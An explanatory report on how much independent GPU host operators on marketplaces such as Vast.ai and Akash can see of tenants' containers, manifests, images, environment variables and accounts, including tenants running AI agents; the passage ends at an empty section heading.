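# What independent GPU host operators can see of tenants' containers

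## How a tenant's container runs on a host's machine

GPU marketplaces are online services where people rent out their graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI) to strangers. The marketplace matches owners with renters and handles the payment. Vast.ai has more than 10,000 listings, on machines ranging from a single gaming PC in somebody's home to large certified data centres. Akash Network does a similar job through a public blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can read. According to Moore's March 2026 conference talk, *Akash Network*, the project began in 2015 and its GPU rentals in 2023.

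The person or firm that owns and runs a rented machine is the *host*, and the computer is the *host machine*. Whoever rents it is the *tenant*. Hosts and tenants rarely know each other, and on Vast.ai a host has no established way to message a tenant. The tenant's program runs on the host's hardware, under an operating system that the host installed. How much the host can learn about the program depends on how it reaches the machine and what separates it from the rest of the machine.

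### What a container is

On both marketplaces, the job nearly always runs in a *container*, which Akash Network's *Containers & Kubernetes* describes as a standard unit of software that packages a program with everything it depends on. A container is started from an *image*, which is a stored package of code, libraries, system tools and settings.

Seen from the host machine, a container is a group of ordinary processes (running programs). All the ordinary containers on a machine share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that allocates memory and processor time and communicates with devices, instead of each having its own. Linux makes each group of processes look, from the inside, like a separate computer.

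Most of that effect comes from *namespaces*. Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)* defines a namespace as a wrapper around a system-wide resource that makes the processes inside appear to have their own copy. When Docker, a widely used container program, starts a container, it creates a set of namespaces that give the container its own process list, network interfaces and view of the files. Process numbers inside the container start again at 1, so the host machine might list the tenant's process 1 as number 48,213, though it is the same process.

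*Control groups* limit how much memory, processor time and disk traffic a container can use, and they track how much it does use. According to Docker's documentation, they play no part in preventing one container from accessing another's data.

Docker's *Storage drivers* explains that Docker downloads each layer of an image separately and stores it on the local disk, usually under /var/lib/docker. The kernel then stacks the layers and presents them as a single file system, with a writable layer on top. If the tenant's program changes a file that came with the image, the system copies the file into the writable layer and changes the copy. In Docker's example, downloading a five-layer Ubuntu image leaves six directories on the disk. What looks to the tenant like a private drive is therefore a set of directories on the host's machine. Akash machines use a different container program, containerd,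 and for a standard cluster the installer in Akash Network's *Provider Playbook* prompts the host to choose where to keep containerd's data.

### From order to running job on Akash

Akash calls the host a "provider". To rent from one, the tenant first writes a text file listing the containers to run, the processors, memory, storage and GPUs they need, and the highest acceptable price. According to Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle*, the tenant then pays a deposit of at least about 5 ACT (a compute credit pegged to the US dollar) into an escrow account and sends a transaction to the blockchain. This opens an *order*, which stays open for about five minutes. Hosts respond with *bids*, most within two minutes. The tenant can choose any bid, not just the cheapest. Accepting a bid creates a *lease*, the agreement between the tenant and that host.

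Hosts rarely bid on tenants' orders by hand. Akash Network's *Provider Service Overview* describes a bid engine that monitors the blockchain for new orders, compares each with the hardware that is free, sets resources aside and calculates a price from the host's own formula. Bidders can see the resources requested, the price limit, any conditions on location or features, and the account that placed the order.

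Much more arrives after the lease. The tenant now uploads a *manifest*, the full instructions for the job, and it goes straight to the host over HTTPS and never onto the blockchain. Akash Network's *Providers & Leases* lists its contents:

- the complete specification of each service
- the environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts and which often include passwords or access keys
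- the network ports
- the login for the image registry, if the image is private

HTTPS encrypts all this as it crosses the internet, but the host's software is at the other end of the connection and has to read the manifest to act on it.

Akash Network's *Manifest Service* describes the steps inside the host's software. If no manifest arrives within five minutes (the default), the software closes the lease so that the hardware does not sit idle. When a manifest arrives, the software checks that it is well formed, that it stays within the lease's limits and that any web addresses it specifies are available. It then passes a valid manifest to a second component, which creates the job in Kubernetes, an open-source system for placing containers on machines and keeping them running. Kubernetes runs containers in units called *pods* on machines called *nodes*. The host machine downloads the images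 and starts the containers, typically within 30 to 60 seconds.

Each deployment gets its own Kubernetes namespace, a named compartment in the cluster's records with resource limits attached. This is different from a Linux namespace. By default, the host's software also refuses to run "privileged" containers, which can access all of the host machine's devices.

While the job runs, the escrow account pays the host about every six seconds until the tenant closes the lease, the money runs out or, rarely, the host ends the lease. The tenant also fetches logs and status from the host's software. To change the image, command or environment variables, the tenant sends the host a new manifest. The host therefore holds the successive versions of the job's instructions, while the blockchain records only a hash (a short fingerprint) of each new version.

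### From offer to running job on Vast.ai

On Vast.ai, the host installs Ubuntu Linux and the NVIDIA drivers, opens ports on the router and adds Vast.ai's hosting daemon (a program that runs continuously in the background). The host then publishes offers for tenants to choose from, each with a GPU model, price, location and end date. One machine can have several offers. If a machine has eight GPUs and the host sets the minimum rental at two, four unrelated tenants can share the machine and its kernel.

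The tenant picks an offer and a *template*, a saved set of launch options that specifies the image, environment variables, ports and startup commands. According to Vast.ai's guide *docker environment*, the template supplies most of the parameters for the underlying Docker command, while the platform sets the resource limits. A tenant who rents one of four GPUs, for instance, gets a quarter of the machine's baseline processor power. Each GPU is rented to only one tenant at a time. The daemon then has Docker download the image and start the container. Host machines cache images after use, which speeds up the next start but means a copy can remain after the rental ends.

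In two of its three launch modes, which provide a remote terminal (SSH) or a Jupyter notebook, Vast.ai injects its own set-up scripts into the container and replaces the image's normal start command. It also adds environment variables to every container, including the tenant's public SSH key and an access key that lets programs inside the container stop or destroy the rental. Any variables the tenant has saved in the account settings automatically go into every container the tenant launches, regardless of which host's machine it runs on.

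Most Vast.ai rentals are containers, and a small share are virtual machines. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, an independent review of GPU clouds, reports that its testers found they were clearly inside a container after logging in.

### Why the isolation runs one way

Namespaces form a tree, with the machine's initial namespace at the root and each container's namespace below it. Linux man-pages' *pid_namespaces(7)* states that a process can see only the processes in its own namespace and those below it. An administrator working on the host is at the root, so the process list there includes everything in every container, while a tenant's list includes only the processes inside the tenant's container. The same rule applies to movement and control. A process can move into a lower namespace but never into a higher one. The first process in a container can ignore most signals, but it cannot block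 a kill or freeze signal from a higher namespace.

The host's operator also has more privileges than the tenant. *Root* is the administrator account, which can read and change everything the operating system controls. Tenants are often root inside their own containers, but Docker removes most of that account's powers, such as loading code into the kernel. Docker's background program runs with full root powers by default, and whoever controls it can start a container with the host machine's entire disk attached. The container's safeguards restrict the tenant but not root outside the container. Docker warns that kernel bugs or careless settings may leave the isolation incomplete, in which case one tenant might reach another.

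Some tenants' containers leave dead processes behind, and if enough of these accumulate, the machine can no longer start new processes. Akash Network's *Kubernetes Cluster Setup with Kubespray* tells hosts to install a script that runs as root every five minutes to deal with this. The script searches all the machine's processes, including tenants', until it finds a dead one. It then writes the names of the parent processes to the system log. If the dead process belongs to a container, the script signals the parent to clean up, and kills the parent if that fails. It reads the names and states of processes, but not the data they are working on. Even this routine maintenance lets the host inspect and kill processes inside a container without asking the tenant.

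A tenant cannot configure a container to hide its data from the host, because the container shares the host's kernel. Whenever a program in the container opens a file or asks for memory, that kernel carries out the request. A tenant can encrypt files on the disk, but the program must decrypt them into memory to use them, and root on the host can read that memory through the kernel.

A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware, which isolates tenants from each other more strongly than containers do. It gives them less protection from the host than from each other. Reshetova and Bilbao write in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* that the host has traditionally had unlimited access to the data of the virtual machines it runs. Only virtual machines whose memory the processor encrypts limit that access.

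| | Ordinary container | Ordinary virtual machine | Encrypted virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | The host machine's, shared with other tenants | Its own | Its own |
| Can root on the host machine read the job's memory? | Yes | Yes | No, as long as the protection is on and intact |
| What stays in the host's hands | Everything | Everything | Processor time, memory supply, network and disk devices, and the power to shut the job down |

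Akash Network's *Confidential Computing*, a draft plan from May 2025, proposes combining the two designs by running each container inside its own small encrypted virtual machine. The draft rejects privileged containers, a simpler option, because a tenant with full access to the host machine could reach other containers' processes and secrets. Anyone with root access to an ordinary host machine can already do this.

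### Who holds root

Hosts need root access to join Akash. The installer in the Akash Network playbook needs root on the machine where it runs and remote login to every node, and any account that isn't root must be able to use *sudo* (the command that runs other commands as root) without a password. Manual installation also requires root or sudo on all nodes. On Vast.ai, the host installs the operating system, and so has root before installing the marketplace's software. Rabid Mining's *Vast.AI SetUp*, a guide written by a host for other hosts, uses sudo for the entire installation.

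These people and firms vary widely in scale. Akash Network's *Provider Hardware Requirements* describes a home lab with one eight-core working machine, no GPU and room for about six deployments, at a cost of $500 to $1,000. It also describes a small data centre with three working machines, perhaps one or two GPUs in each, and about 40 deployments, and a larger one with ten or more working machines, separate GPU nodes and over 200 deployments, at a cost of $50,000 to $200,000. Moore's example of provider hardware was an ordinary Intel desktop processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. On Vast.ai, the smallest host might be somebody with one gaming card and a good internet connection.

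In a home set-up, one person is the owner, system administrator and Kubernetes administrator, and Akash's installer lets one machine fill every role in the cluster. In a data centre, the staff have root access and may never have met the owner. A Kubernetes administrator there does not have to log in to the machine that runs a job, because the cluster's central controls cover every machine. Akash's recommended checks after installation include a command that lists the pods in every namespace.

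Tenants often cannot tell what sort of host they are renting from. Vast.ai lets users track data centres by ID number and filter for certified ones, but SemiAnalysis found that the platform generally gives a machine's location without naming the firm behind it. Root access does not mean that hosts inspect tenants' containers. They need it to install drivers and keep the machine running through a tenant's week-long job, and they presumably use it mostly for routine tasks such as clearing out dead processes.

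### Training, inference and agents

Vast.ai's *Overview* lists "training, inference, and development" as uses for the company's containers. An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called *weights*. *Training* changes the weights. The program runs the model on a batch of examples, measures how wrong the output is, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly. It then repeats the process with the next batch, often many thousands of times. *Inference* runs a finished model to produce output, such as a chatbot's answer to a question, and leaves the weights unchanged.

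An *AI agent* is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions for tools to carry out. The model receives a goal and a record of what has happened so far, and produces the next step, such as a command to run or a web page to fetch. Ordinary code carries out the step, adds the result to the record, and calls the model again. The model's part of this work is inference, so on the GPU an agent looks like any other inference job. It differs from other inference jobs in the commands, downloads and file changes that happen between calls to the model.

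What a host can see of an agent depends largely on where the agent's model runs. A *self-hosted agent* runs its model on the rented machine, so the weights sit on the host's disk and in the GPU's memory, and the GPU works at every step. An *API-backed agent* runs only its loop and tools on the rented machine and sends each step to a model elsewhere through another company's API. It hardly needs a GPU, so a host who watched only the GPU would miss it. Its traces are a key for the model service, usually in its settings, and a long series of connections to that service.

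AI agents are already an ordinary workload on these machines. For the sample deployment in the talk, Moore launched OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent for which Akash has a ready-made template. The trial account Moore used requires no cryptocurrency wallet and limits each deployment to 24 hours.

An *autonomous agent* is one that runs with no person directing it or answering for it. An agent that someone does supervise may run identical software. The host would receive the same manifest whether the person who started OpenClaw from that template checked on it every few minutes or never came back.

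## What the marketplaces say about host access

Marketplaces differ in how plainly they tell tenants that a host can read their data. The bluntest is Lium, a GPU marketplace that calls each rented container a "pod". Lium's *Pod Security* lists what a host can do on any machine without hardware encryption:

- read every file in the container, including files that the tenant's programs create while running
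- read environment variables, along with any passwords or keys in them
- extract keys and decrypted tokens from the memory of running programs
- observe unencrypted network traffic
- replace or modify the container

Lium calls the host's access to tenants' containers "a fundamental property of how Linux containers work". Tenants should assume that the host has this access unless the machine has an encryption label.

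Lium also lists what tenants should never put on an unencrypted machine, including cryptocurrency keys, database passwords, valuable model weights and API keys for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Running an API-backed agent conflicts with this advice because the agent needs such a key. Lium recommends that tenants who have to use an unencrypted machine fetch short-lived keys from an outside store while the job runs, give them as few permissions as possible, and replace them all when the rental ends. The host can still read these keys in memory, so these steps only limit what a thief could do with them.

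Vast.ai's *Security FAQ* describes in detail how containers separate tenants from one another. On protection from hosts, it notes only that security "varies significantly", from top-tier data centres to individuals with "less formal" measures. It recommends certified data centres for sensitive work and advises tenants to encrypt stored data and keep credentials off rented machines. It does not mention that a host can read a running container.

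The company's *Instances Guide* states, "Hosts can technically access files on their machines". It also warns tenants to use Cloud Sync only in trusted data centres. Cloud Sync copies data between a rental and the tenant's account at another cloud company. The guide gives no reason for the warning, but the feature presumably exposes the tenant's cloud login to the host.

A tenant who read only Vast.ai's blog could easily conclude that hosts cannot see into containers. *Running Private AI Models Without the Risk of Data Exposure* (2025) describes the container's environment as "separate from the host system" but does not mention that the host can still look inside it. Vast.ai's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which invites researchers to report security flaws, also focuses on protecting the host. Its priorities include flaws in the host software and ways for a tenant to break out of a container.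 They do not include ways for a host to look into one, and the policy excludes attacks that require physical access.

### Reputation, audits and certified data centres

In *Confidential Compute Comes to Akash*, Akash's founder, Osuri, writes that until 2026 tenants relied on the host's reputation, security audits and an assumption that operators "lacked the time or incentive to inspect individual containers". Osuri considers this acceptable for a game server but not for medical records or valuable model weights. The post announces Akash's encrypted option, so Osuri had a reason to stress the weakness of the old arrangement. The new option is opt-in and few hosts offer it so far, so ordinary Akash jobs still depend on the old safeguards.

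An audit may reveal little about a host's conduct. Akash's *Operations*, an overview for hosts, describes the official audit as a checklist of the machine's published attributes, membership of Akash's Discord server, a benchmark job and a request on GitHub. These steps could confirm that the advertised hardware exists and works, but they wouldn't show whether the host reads tenants' files.

Vast.ai makes a similar argument about incentives in *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance*. It says that hosts take a long time to earn trusted status, that misusing data could ruin their reputation, and that finding and exploiting a valuable dataset costs money. This is a reasonable argument that large-scale theft is unlikely. It is weaker for API keys and wallet files, which a simple search can often find because their formats are recognisable. It hardly applies to a host who is just curious, since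 looking at a tenant's process list takes almost no effort and the tenant is unlikely to find out.

Vast.ai offers two main levels of assurance. *Verified* status for ordinary hosts depends largely on reliability and performance. The *Secure Cloud* tier contains only data centres certified to at least ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Vast.ai collects documents on who owns the firms that run them and where their money comes from, and the firms sign an additional data agreement. They also restrict entry to their buildings and keep security video for at least 90 days. These measures reduce the number of people who can get at a machine and make a culprit easier to identify, but the data centre's administrators still have root access.

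The largest AI companies set stricter terms. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), an investigation of specialist GPU clouds, reports that leading labs rent whole physical machines and generally limit the cloud's staff to read-only access. A tenant who briefly rents one gaming card lacks the bargaining power to get such terms.

### What the rules forbid

The *Supplier Hosting Agreement* (2024) of TensorDock, another GPU marketplace, forbids hosts to access customer data, or the rented services that customers are using, without TensorDock's prior written consent. It does not require the tenant's consent. "Customer data" covers all data, software and information that customers put on the machine, so the ban extends to images and settings as well as files. It is less clear whether the ban covers telemetry, because a host who checks how much power a machine is drawing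 has arguably not accessed anything of the customer's.

A host who seriously or repeatedly breaks TensorDock's agreement can lose the account and past earnings, and is liable for losses from a breach of confidentiality, but such a breach is hard to detect. TensorDock's monitoring service detects when a server has been offline for two minutes, and the agreement sets penalties of five hours' earnings for a short outage and five times the lost earnings for one of an hour or more. The agreement describes no comparable way to detect that a host has read a tenant's files.

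Under TensorDock's agreement, a host may ask to end a contract over a customer's conduct only with "documented evidence of illegal activities", but may not look inside the rental for that evidence without permission. The evidence would probably have to come from outside the rental, perhaps from a complaint or network traffic. TensorDock accepts that a host's security systems may cut off malicious traffic, and it charges no penalty for the interruption.

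Vast.ai does not allow hosts to look at tenants' files, but it cannot stop them on machines they physically control. Every host accepts a hosting agreement, and each rental commits the host to protecting the tenant's data.

Vast.ai's privacy terms are more detailed, but they mainly bind the company itself. Its *Data Processing Agreement* allows Vast.ai to process personal data only on the customer's documented instructions and requires it to limit staff access to people who need it. Any subcontractor that handles the data must sign a written contract with at least the same protection, and the definition of a subcontractor seems broad enough to include a host. Vast.ai must also notify the customer promptly of any personal data breach it learns about.

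These terms cover personal data as defined by European privacy law. Model weights, source code and an agent's API keys would generally not be covered unless they contained information about identifiable people. Customers have a right to audit, but Vast.ai can normally satisfy it with its latest SOC 2 report, an outside auditor's assessment of a company's controls. That report is unlikely to show whether someone hosting from a home PC copied a tenant's folder.

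Akash's guides to leases, monitoring and daily operations contain no rule about what a host may inspect. Osuri concedes that "trust the operator" cannot serve as a verifiable control in regulatory paperwork.

None of these documents mentions a marketplace catching or punishing a host for reading a tenant's data. Vast.ai claims a six-year record with "no major incidents" but doesn't define a major incident. Even if true, the claim is weak evidence that hosts don't look, because tenants would rarely notice.

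### What hosts see without trying

Much of what a host sees in ordinary work concerns the machine and payments. On Akash, the standard tools also come close to showing the host what a job contains. Akash's *Monitoring* covers the first two rows below, and *Lease Management* covers the other two.

| What the host opens | What appears | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Status report | Number of leases; processors, memory and storage in use; free capacity on each machine | Checking capacity |
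| Log of the host's software | Tenants' account addresses, order numbers, bid prices, errors | Checking that bidding works |
| List of manifests | The account and lease numbers attached to each job | Finding jobs that outlived their lease |
| A single manifest | The tenant's instructions, including the image name | Matching a job to its lease |

In Akash's sample status report, one entry uses 8 processor units and 8 gigabytes of memory, and another uses 100 units and 420 gigabytes. A host could tell that the second entry is much larger, but not what either is for. The host needs only the account and lease numbers, but the command for a single manifest also shows the instructions. The sample in Akash's *Provider Lease Management*, an older guide, shows a small job running an image called "docker-supermario".

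Akash has instructed hosts to read and edit tenants' manifests, though only to get broken jobs running again. In early versions of its host software, a restart could erase the start command from a tenant's manifest, leaving a broken duplicate of the job. The older guide tells hosts to save copies of all manifests to disk, print the start commands of the affected jobs and write the missing commands back. Akash points out that hosts can do this without involving the customer. The saved copies would contain any passwords that tenants had put in their manifests. A related check prints the start commands of jobs with permanent storage, and Akash blanked out several settings in the sample output before publishing it.

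*Operations* describes a less intrusive routine. Each day the host checks the logs for errors, looks at the active leases and how heavily tenants are using the machine, and checks that bidding works. Weekly tasks include checking backups and the expiry dates of security certificates, and monthly tasks include updating software and reviewing prices. No task on the list involves opening a tenant's files, reading a program's memory or recording the content of network traffic.

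Vast.ai hosts have also built their own tools. *vast.ai tools*, a collection on GitHub, includes a dashboard for monitoring a machine and its earnings remotely, and a program that sends a message if the machine goes offline. Another program changes the GPU's power limit, fan speed and clock speeds, using one default profile for all renters and separate profiles for containers running the host's own jobs. This program presumably has to detect which container is running, but it doesn't need to detect what a renter's container is doing.

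These guides and tools contain no evidence that hosts routinely inspect the contents of tenants' containers. That doesn't rule it out, since a host who read tenants' files for private reasons would be unlikely to publish instructions.

### What hosts do about unwanted jobs

The clearest documented case of hosts screening tenants' jobs is a short script in Akash's older guide. Every five minutes it reads the image names in all the manifests on the host's cluster and compares them with a list of images the host doesn't want. If a name matches, the script closes the lease. It does nothing until the host activates the list.

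The guide's two sample entries are PacketStream and Traffmonetizer, programs that let people earn money by sharing an internet connection. On a rented machine, the tenant would be selling the use of the host's connection, and outsiders' traffic would appear to come from the host. Neither program mines cryptocurrency. Some hosts mine it themselves, and *vast.ai tools* includes a mining image and a program that sets rental prices partly by how profitable mining is.

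Akash calls the script "suboptimal". The manifest, which includes the image name, arrives too late to affect the host's bid, so an unwanted job may run for a few minutes before the next check. Closing the job's lease can also force the host's software to restart. The script checks only image names, so it would miss an unwanted program in an image with a different name and close a harmless job whose image name matched.

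*Operations* still lists blocking particular images as one of a host's tasks, but Akash's current lease guide warns hosts not to close leases automatically by the old method of running commands inside the host's software. It advises hosts who want an automatic policy to use a separate key with limited powers, write exact rules for which jobs to allow or refuse, record every transaction and test the policy before switching it on. The guide does not specify which jobs to refuse.

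Akash gives hosts four reason codes for closing a lease: an unstable job or environment, planned removal of the machine, a manifest that didn't arrive in time, and "unspecified". None covers abuse, so a host who evicted a tenant for reselling bandwidth would probably choose "unspecified", and other hosts couldn't learn the reason from the code. The host can close the lease, but only the tenant can close the deployment and recover the deposit, according to Akash's *Provider FAQ and Guide*. The tenant can then take the same job to another host.

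## What the image, manifest and account reveal

A host knows a good deal about a job before any of the tenant's programs run, because the host's software needs the image's name, the start command, the settings, the ports to open and the amount of hardware to set aside. The marketplace also ties the rental to an account. On Akash, part of this information is public.

### Who receives what

On Akash, the order is public, and the manifest goes only to the host that wins the lease. According to Akash Network's *Environment Variables & Secrets*, the environment variables in the manifest "never touch the blockchain", but they reach the host in plain text.

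According to the code documentation on pkg.go.dev, the blockchain records each deployment's owner wallet address, sequence number, start time, a 32-byte hash and whether the deployment is active. The order adds the processors, memory, storage and GPUs the job needs, along with the type of connection, which can be a shared web address, a random port or a leased IP address.

A host's bidding software uses only this public part. Akash Network's *Akash Provider FAQ and Guide* includes a log from May 2022 in which the software detects an order for a tenth of a processor core and 256 megabytes of storage, and finishes bidding about a third of a second later. The order doesn't include an image name.

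Akash Network's own *Architectural Overview* contradicts this, calling the manifest "a public, cryptographically signed document on the blockchain". But its examples are hardware minimums, region and maximum price, which are public, so the page probably uses "manifest" loosely to mean the order.

Outsiders can still learn a little from the hash. Akash Network's *Akash SDK*, a reference for programmers, describes it as a SHA-256 hash of the manifest. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the manifest, but anyone can hash a manifest they already have and compare the two hashes. An outsider could therefore probably tell if a tenant had launched one of Akash's published templates unchanged. Any change to the template, such as adding a password, would produce a different hash.

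Vast.ai, which has no public ledger, passes the tenant's choices to the host machine, mostly as Docker options. Vast.ai's *Template Settings* lists the image, ports, environment variables, launch mode, start-up script and disk space. A tenant with a private image also supplies a registry login so that the host machine can download the image. Vast.ai encrypts the variables stored in a tenant's account settings, but the container receives them in readable form.

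| Information | Anyone reading Akash's blockchain | The chosen Akash host | A Vast.ai host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant's account | Wallet address | Wallet address | SSH public key and rental number |
| Processors, memory, disk, GPUs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Image name and start command | No, only a hash | Yes | Yes |
| Environment variables and registry login | No, only a hash | Yes | Yes |
| Ports | Kind of connection | Exact numbers | Exact numbers |
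| Files inside the image | No | Yes | Yes |

A host that receives a tenant's registry login to pull one private image could also use it to download the tenant's other private images, unless the tenant has restricted the login.

### What is inside the image

Once the host machine has downloaded an image, the host has a complete copy and can examine it without starting it.

An image's name usually gives its registry, owner, program and version. One of Akash's sample manifests uses "ghcr.io/myorg/backend:v1.0", which would be version 1.0 of the program "backend", from the organisation "myorg", on GitHub's registry. A real company's name there could identify the tenant much more directly than a wallet address. But the name doesn't guarantee what the image contains, because the owner can put different contents under the same name, and the tag "latest" normally moves with each new release.

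The *digest* is more reliable because it is a hash that identifies one exact version of the image. If it matches a public image, the host knows which software the tenant chose and can often read its source code. A block list of digests would be harder to evade than the list of image names in Akash's older guide for hosts. Renaming an image wouldn't get past it, although rebuilding the image with a trivial change would.

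The host can also read the image's build history, which lists the instructions that produced its layers. It might show that the builder installed Python, added PyTorch (a library for building and running AI models), copied in a folder called "trainer" and set a start command. If one layer adds a file and a later layer deletes it, the file no longer appears in the container but stays in the earlier layer. Builders sometimes leave passwords or source code in images this way. A builder can remove most of the history by copying only the finished program into a fresh image.

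Scanning software automates some of this work. Vulnerability scanners such as Trivy list the packages in an image and compare their versions with databases of known flaws, which could show a host that a library is outdated. Malware scanners compare files with the signatures of known malicious programs and could find a common cryptocurrency miner. The host could also search for model weights, which often have recognisable file formats, and compare their hashes with those of public models.

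None of these tools can determine what the tenant intends to do. A scan might find a web browser, a library for calling a language model and a program that runs shell commands. An agent would need all three, but so might a company testing its website or a researcher collecting web pages for a model to summarise. A scan can also miss a malicious program that matches no known signature. Many AI images contain no model weights, because weights are large and the container can download them after it starts.

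### One manifest, line by line

In July 2026, Osuri published a complete order file for running a small chatbot model on Akash with Ollama, a free program that downloads and runs language models. The file contains both the public order and the private instructions, so the winning host would have everything in it.

The start command runs a short shell script that starts the Ollama server in the background, checks every second until the server responds, and downloads Llama 3.2 3B, a model from Meta with about three billion weights. The script then waits, which keeps the container running.

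| Line | What the host can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Image: ollama/ollama:latest | The tenant is starting with standard software for running models | What the model is for |
| Port 11434, open to the internet | The model can take requests from outside | Whether people, apps or agents send them |
| Command: start the Ollama server | The server should run from the beginning | What else the tenant will run later |
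| Command: download llama3.2:3b | The first model is small and public | Whether the tenant will add other models |
| Encryption: cpu-gpu | The tenant wants the job's memory hidden from the host | Whether the data is sensitive |
| 4 processor cores, 16 GB of memory, 20 GB of disk | The job can't exceed these limits | How much it will use |
| One NVIDIA GPU | The tenant will accept any NVIDIA model | How busy the GPU will be |
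| Price limit: 100,000 units per block | The tenant's bidding ceiling | What the job is worth to the tenant |
| Signed by: one auditor's address | The tenant accepts only hosts that this auditor has approved | Anything about the job |
| Count: 1 | This order is for one copy | Whether the tenant has copies elsewhere |

The first four lines are strong evidence of inference, because Ollama runs finished models and doesn't train them. The tenant could still open a shell in the container and install training software without changing the manifest.

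A public port is weak evidence by itself because, according to Akash Network's syntax reference, every deployment must have at least one. Port 11434 is more useful because it is Ollama's default. Osuri's sample request to the model includes no password or key, so apparently anyone who found the address could use the model. Ollama also accepts requests to download more models through the same port, and 20 GB of disk leaves room for them, so Llama 3.2 3B might be only the first of several.

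The price limit could easily mislead a host into thinking the job is valuable. It is set per block in millionths of an ACT, Akash's dollar-pegged credit, and at about 600 blocks an hour it comes to roughly $60 an hour. Akash Network's *GPU Deployments* gives a typical price of $2.50 to $4 an hour for an H100, a much more powerful GPU than this model needs. The limit looks like a placeholder that guarantees bids.

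The encryption setting is public, and it doesn't hide the manifest from the host. Akash Network's *Confidential Compute via Kata Containers* explains that the software copies the setting into the order's public conditions so that only hosts with suitable hardware bid. Anyone reading the blockchain can therefore see which tenants asked for encryption.

The host can also learn from what the file leaves out. It has no environment variables, so the tenant isn't passing in any API keys at startup. It has no registry login because the image is public. It requests no permanent storage, so the container will lose its downloaded model if it restarts.

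The host still can't tell what the model will be used for. Osuri's published test asked the model which continent the USA is in. An agent could instead send thousands of requests to the same port, using the model to choose each of its actions. The manifest would be identical, and the agent's loop and tools would run on a laptop or another host's machine.

### Generic images and start-up downloads

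Many manifests reveal less than this one. A sample in Akash Network's *Example GPU SDLs* requests one NVIDIA GPU and starts a plain Ubuntu Linux image. Its command prints how long the machine has been running and then sleeps forever. The manifest opens a port, but the command starts nothing to answer requests there. The tenant could log in later and run anything that fits within the resource limits. Those limits are the only real clue, since one gigabyte of memory and one of disk would rule out most AI models.

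Vast.ai's SSH and notebook launch modes have a similar effect because they replace the image's start command. The host then sees the same kind of start command for a student's notebook, a training run and an agent. The third mode keeps the image's start command, which is more likely to name the tenant's program.

Docker's standard list of running containers gives each one's image, start command and open ports. In an example from Docker's manual, one of two containers has "redis" in both its image name and its command, which identifies it as Redis, a database program. The other has the label "webapp", but its image is plain Ubuntu and its command is only a shell. Without the label, which anyone can set to anything, a host could not tell what the container was for.

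Tenants can also keep instructions out of the manifest by having the container fetch them. Vast.ai's templates accept a variable containing the web address of a set-up script, and Akash suggests a similar method for configuration files. The host can see the address and may be able to download the same script. But the tenant can change the script between starts, or make it available only to the container. To inspect files that arrive after the start, the host needs access to the running container.

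Common base images reveal little about what a tenant is running. Akash's list for GPU jobs includes NVIDIA's basic software and two AI libraries, PyTorch and TensorFlow. People use PyTorch for both training and inference. The GPU model isn't conclusive either, since Akash recommends the A6000 for large-model inference, professional rendering and 3D design.

Akash tenants can request a fast connection between GPUs on different machines. This reveals more about the job than other hardware requests do, because few jobs need such a connection except training across several machines or running a model too large for one. The request is included in the public order, so hosts that lose the bidding can see it too.

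### What the environment variables add

The environment variables can be the most revealing part of a manifest. Their names alone often show which outside services a program uses. Akash's examples include keys for Stripe, which processes payments, and SendGrid, which sends email. A database address may contain a username, a password, the server's location and the database's name. If the server belongs to a company, the host may learn who the tenant is.

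Akash advises tenants to keep secrets in an outside store and have the program fetch them when it starts. In Akash's examples, however, the access token for that store is an environment variable, so the host receives it and could probably fetch the same secrets unless the store limits who can use the token or how often. Akash recommends replacing secrets after a deployment closes, which would make any copies useless from then on.

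An API key for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models suggests that the program calls a model hosted elsewhere. If the image is also called OpenClaw, the host has good reason to think the tenant is running an API-backed agent. If the image is generic, the key could equally be for a customer-service chatbot, a coding assistant or a test that compares models' answers.

The first manifest may also go out of date, since a tenant could start with a harmless test program and send new instructions an hour later. But Akash Network doesn't let tenants change the hardware, the ports or the number of copies without opening a new deployment, so those details stay accurate for the whole lease.

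### What a wallet or account adds

On Akash, a wallet address links a tenant's jobs. Anyone can look up on the blockchain every deployment an address has opened, active or closed, and the address's current balance. A host can therefore see what a new tenant has rented from other hosts, how much hardware each job requested and what it cost. Moore describes bids and prices as "permanently recorded and readable by all".

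The samples in Akash's 2022 guide show how easy this is. In a table of one host's earnings, one address has two leases, worth about $3.44 and $2.04 a month. The same address owns the deployment that ran the Super Mario image. Akash's tools normally number a deployment by the current height of the blockchain, so the number also indicates when the deployment was created. The first two deployments began about 43 minutes apart, and the Super Mario one about four days later. All three were probably the guide writer's own tests, but the address doesn't confirm that.

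A history like this can reveal habits. An address that rents the same GPU every night probably belongs to a scheduled job. If an address opens a new lease within minutes of losing an old one, software is probably monitoring its leases. Companies automate their rentals in both ways, so neither pattern indicates an agent.

The address doesn't always lead to whoever is paying. One account can authorise another to pay deposits from its funds, up to a set limit. Tenants who pay by card through Akash's Console website use a wallet that Console manages for them, and the host sees the wallet but not the card. One person can also have many wallets, and a company can use one wallet to run jobs for many customers.

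A wallet also doesn't show that a person is present. When a manifest arrives, the host's software checks an access token signed with the wallet's key. A valid token shows that the sender had the key or had access to something that held it. Akash's programming reference includes sample code that loads a wallet from its recovery phrase, creates a deployment, looks up the bids and accepts one. A separate code library, described in Docs.rs' *akash-deploy-rs 0.0.5*, covers the process through to sending the manifest. A person's script, a company's server and an autonomous agent could all run this code, and their signatures would look the same to the host.

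Vast.ai hosts get less identifying information. SemiAnalysis notes that tenants pay Vast.ai through Stripe, Coinbase or Crypto.com. The host is not part of that transaction. Vast.ai's *Docker Execution Environment* lists the variables that the platform puts in every container, which include the tenant's SSH public key but no name, email address or payment details.

The SSH key comes from the tenant's account page, so it stays the same from one rental to the next until the tenant changes it. A host who kept a record of these keys could recognise a returning tenant. SSH keys often end with a comment giving the username and computer used to create them. GitHub publishes its users' public keys, so a host might match a key to a GitHub account. But a program can create an SSH key and a GitHub account can belong to a bot, so even a match wouldn't prove that a person started the rental.

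## What root access shows inside a running container

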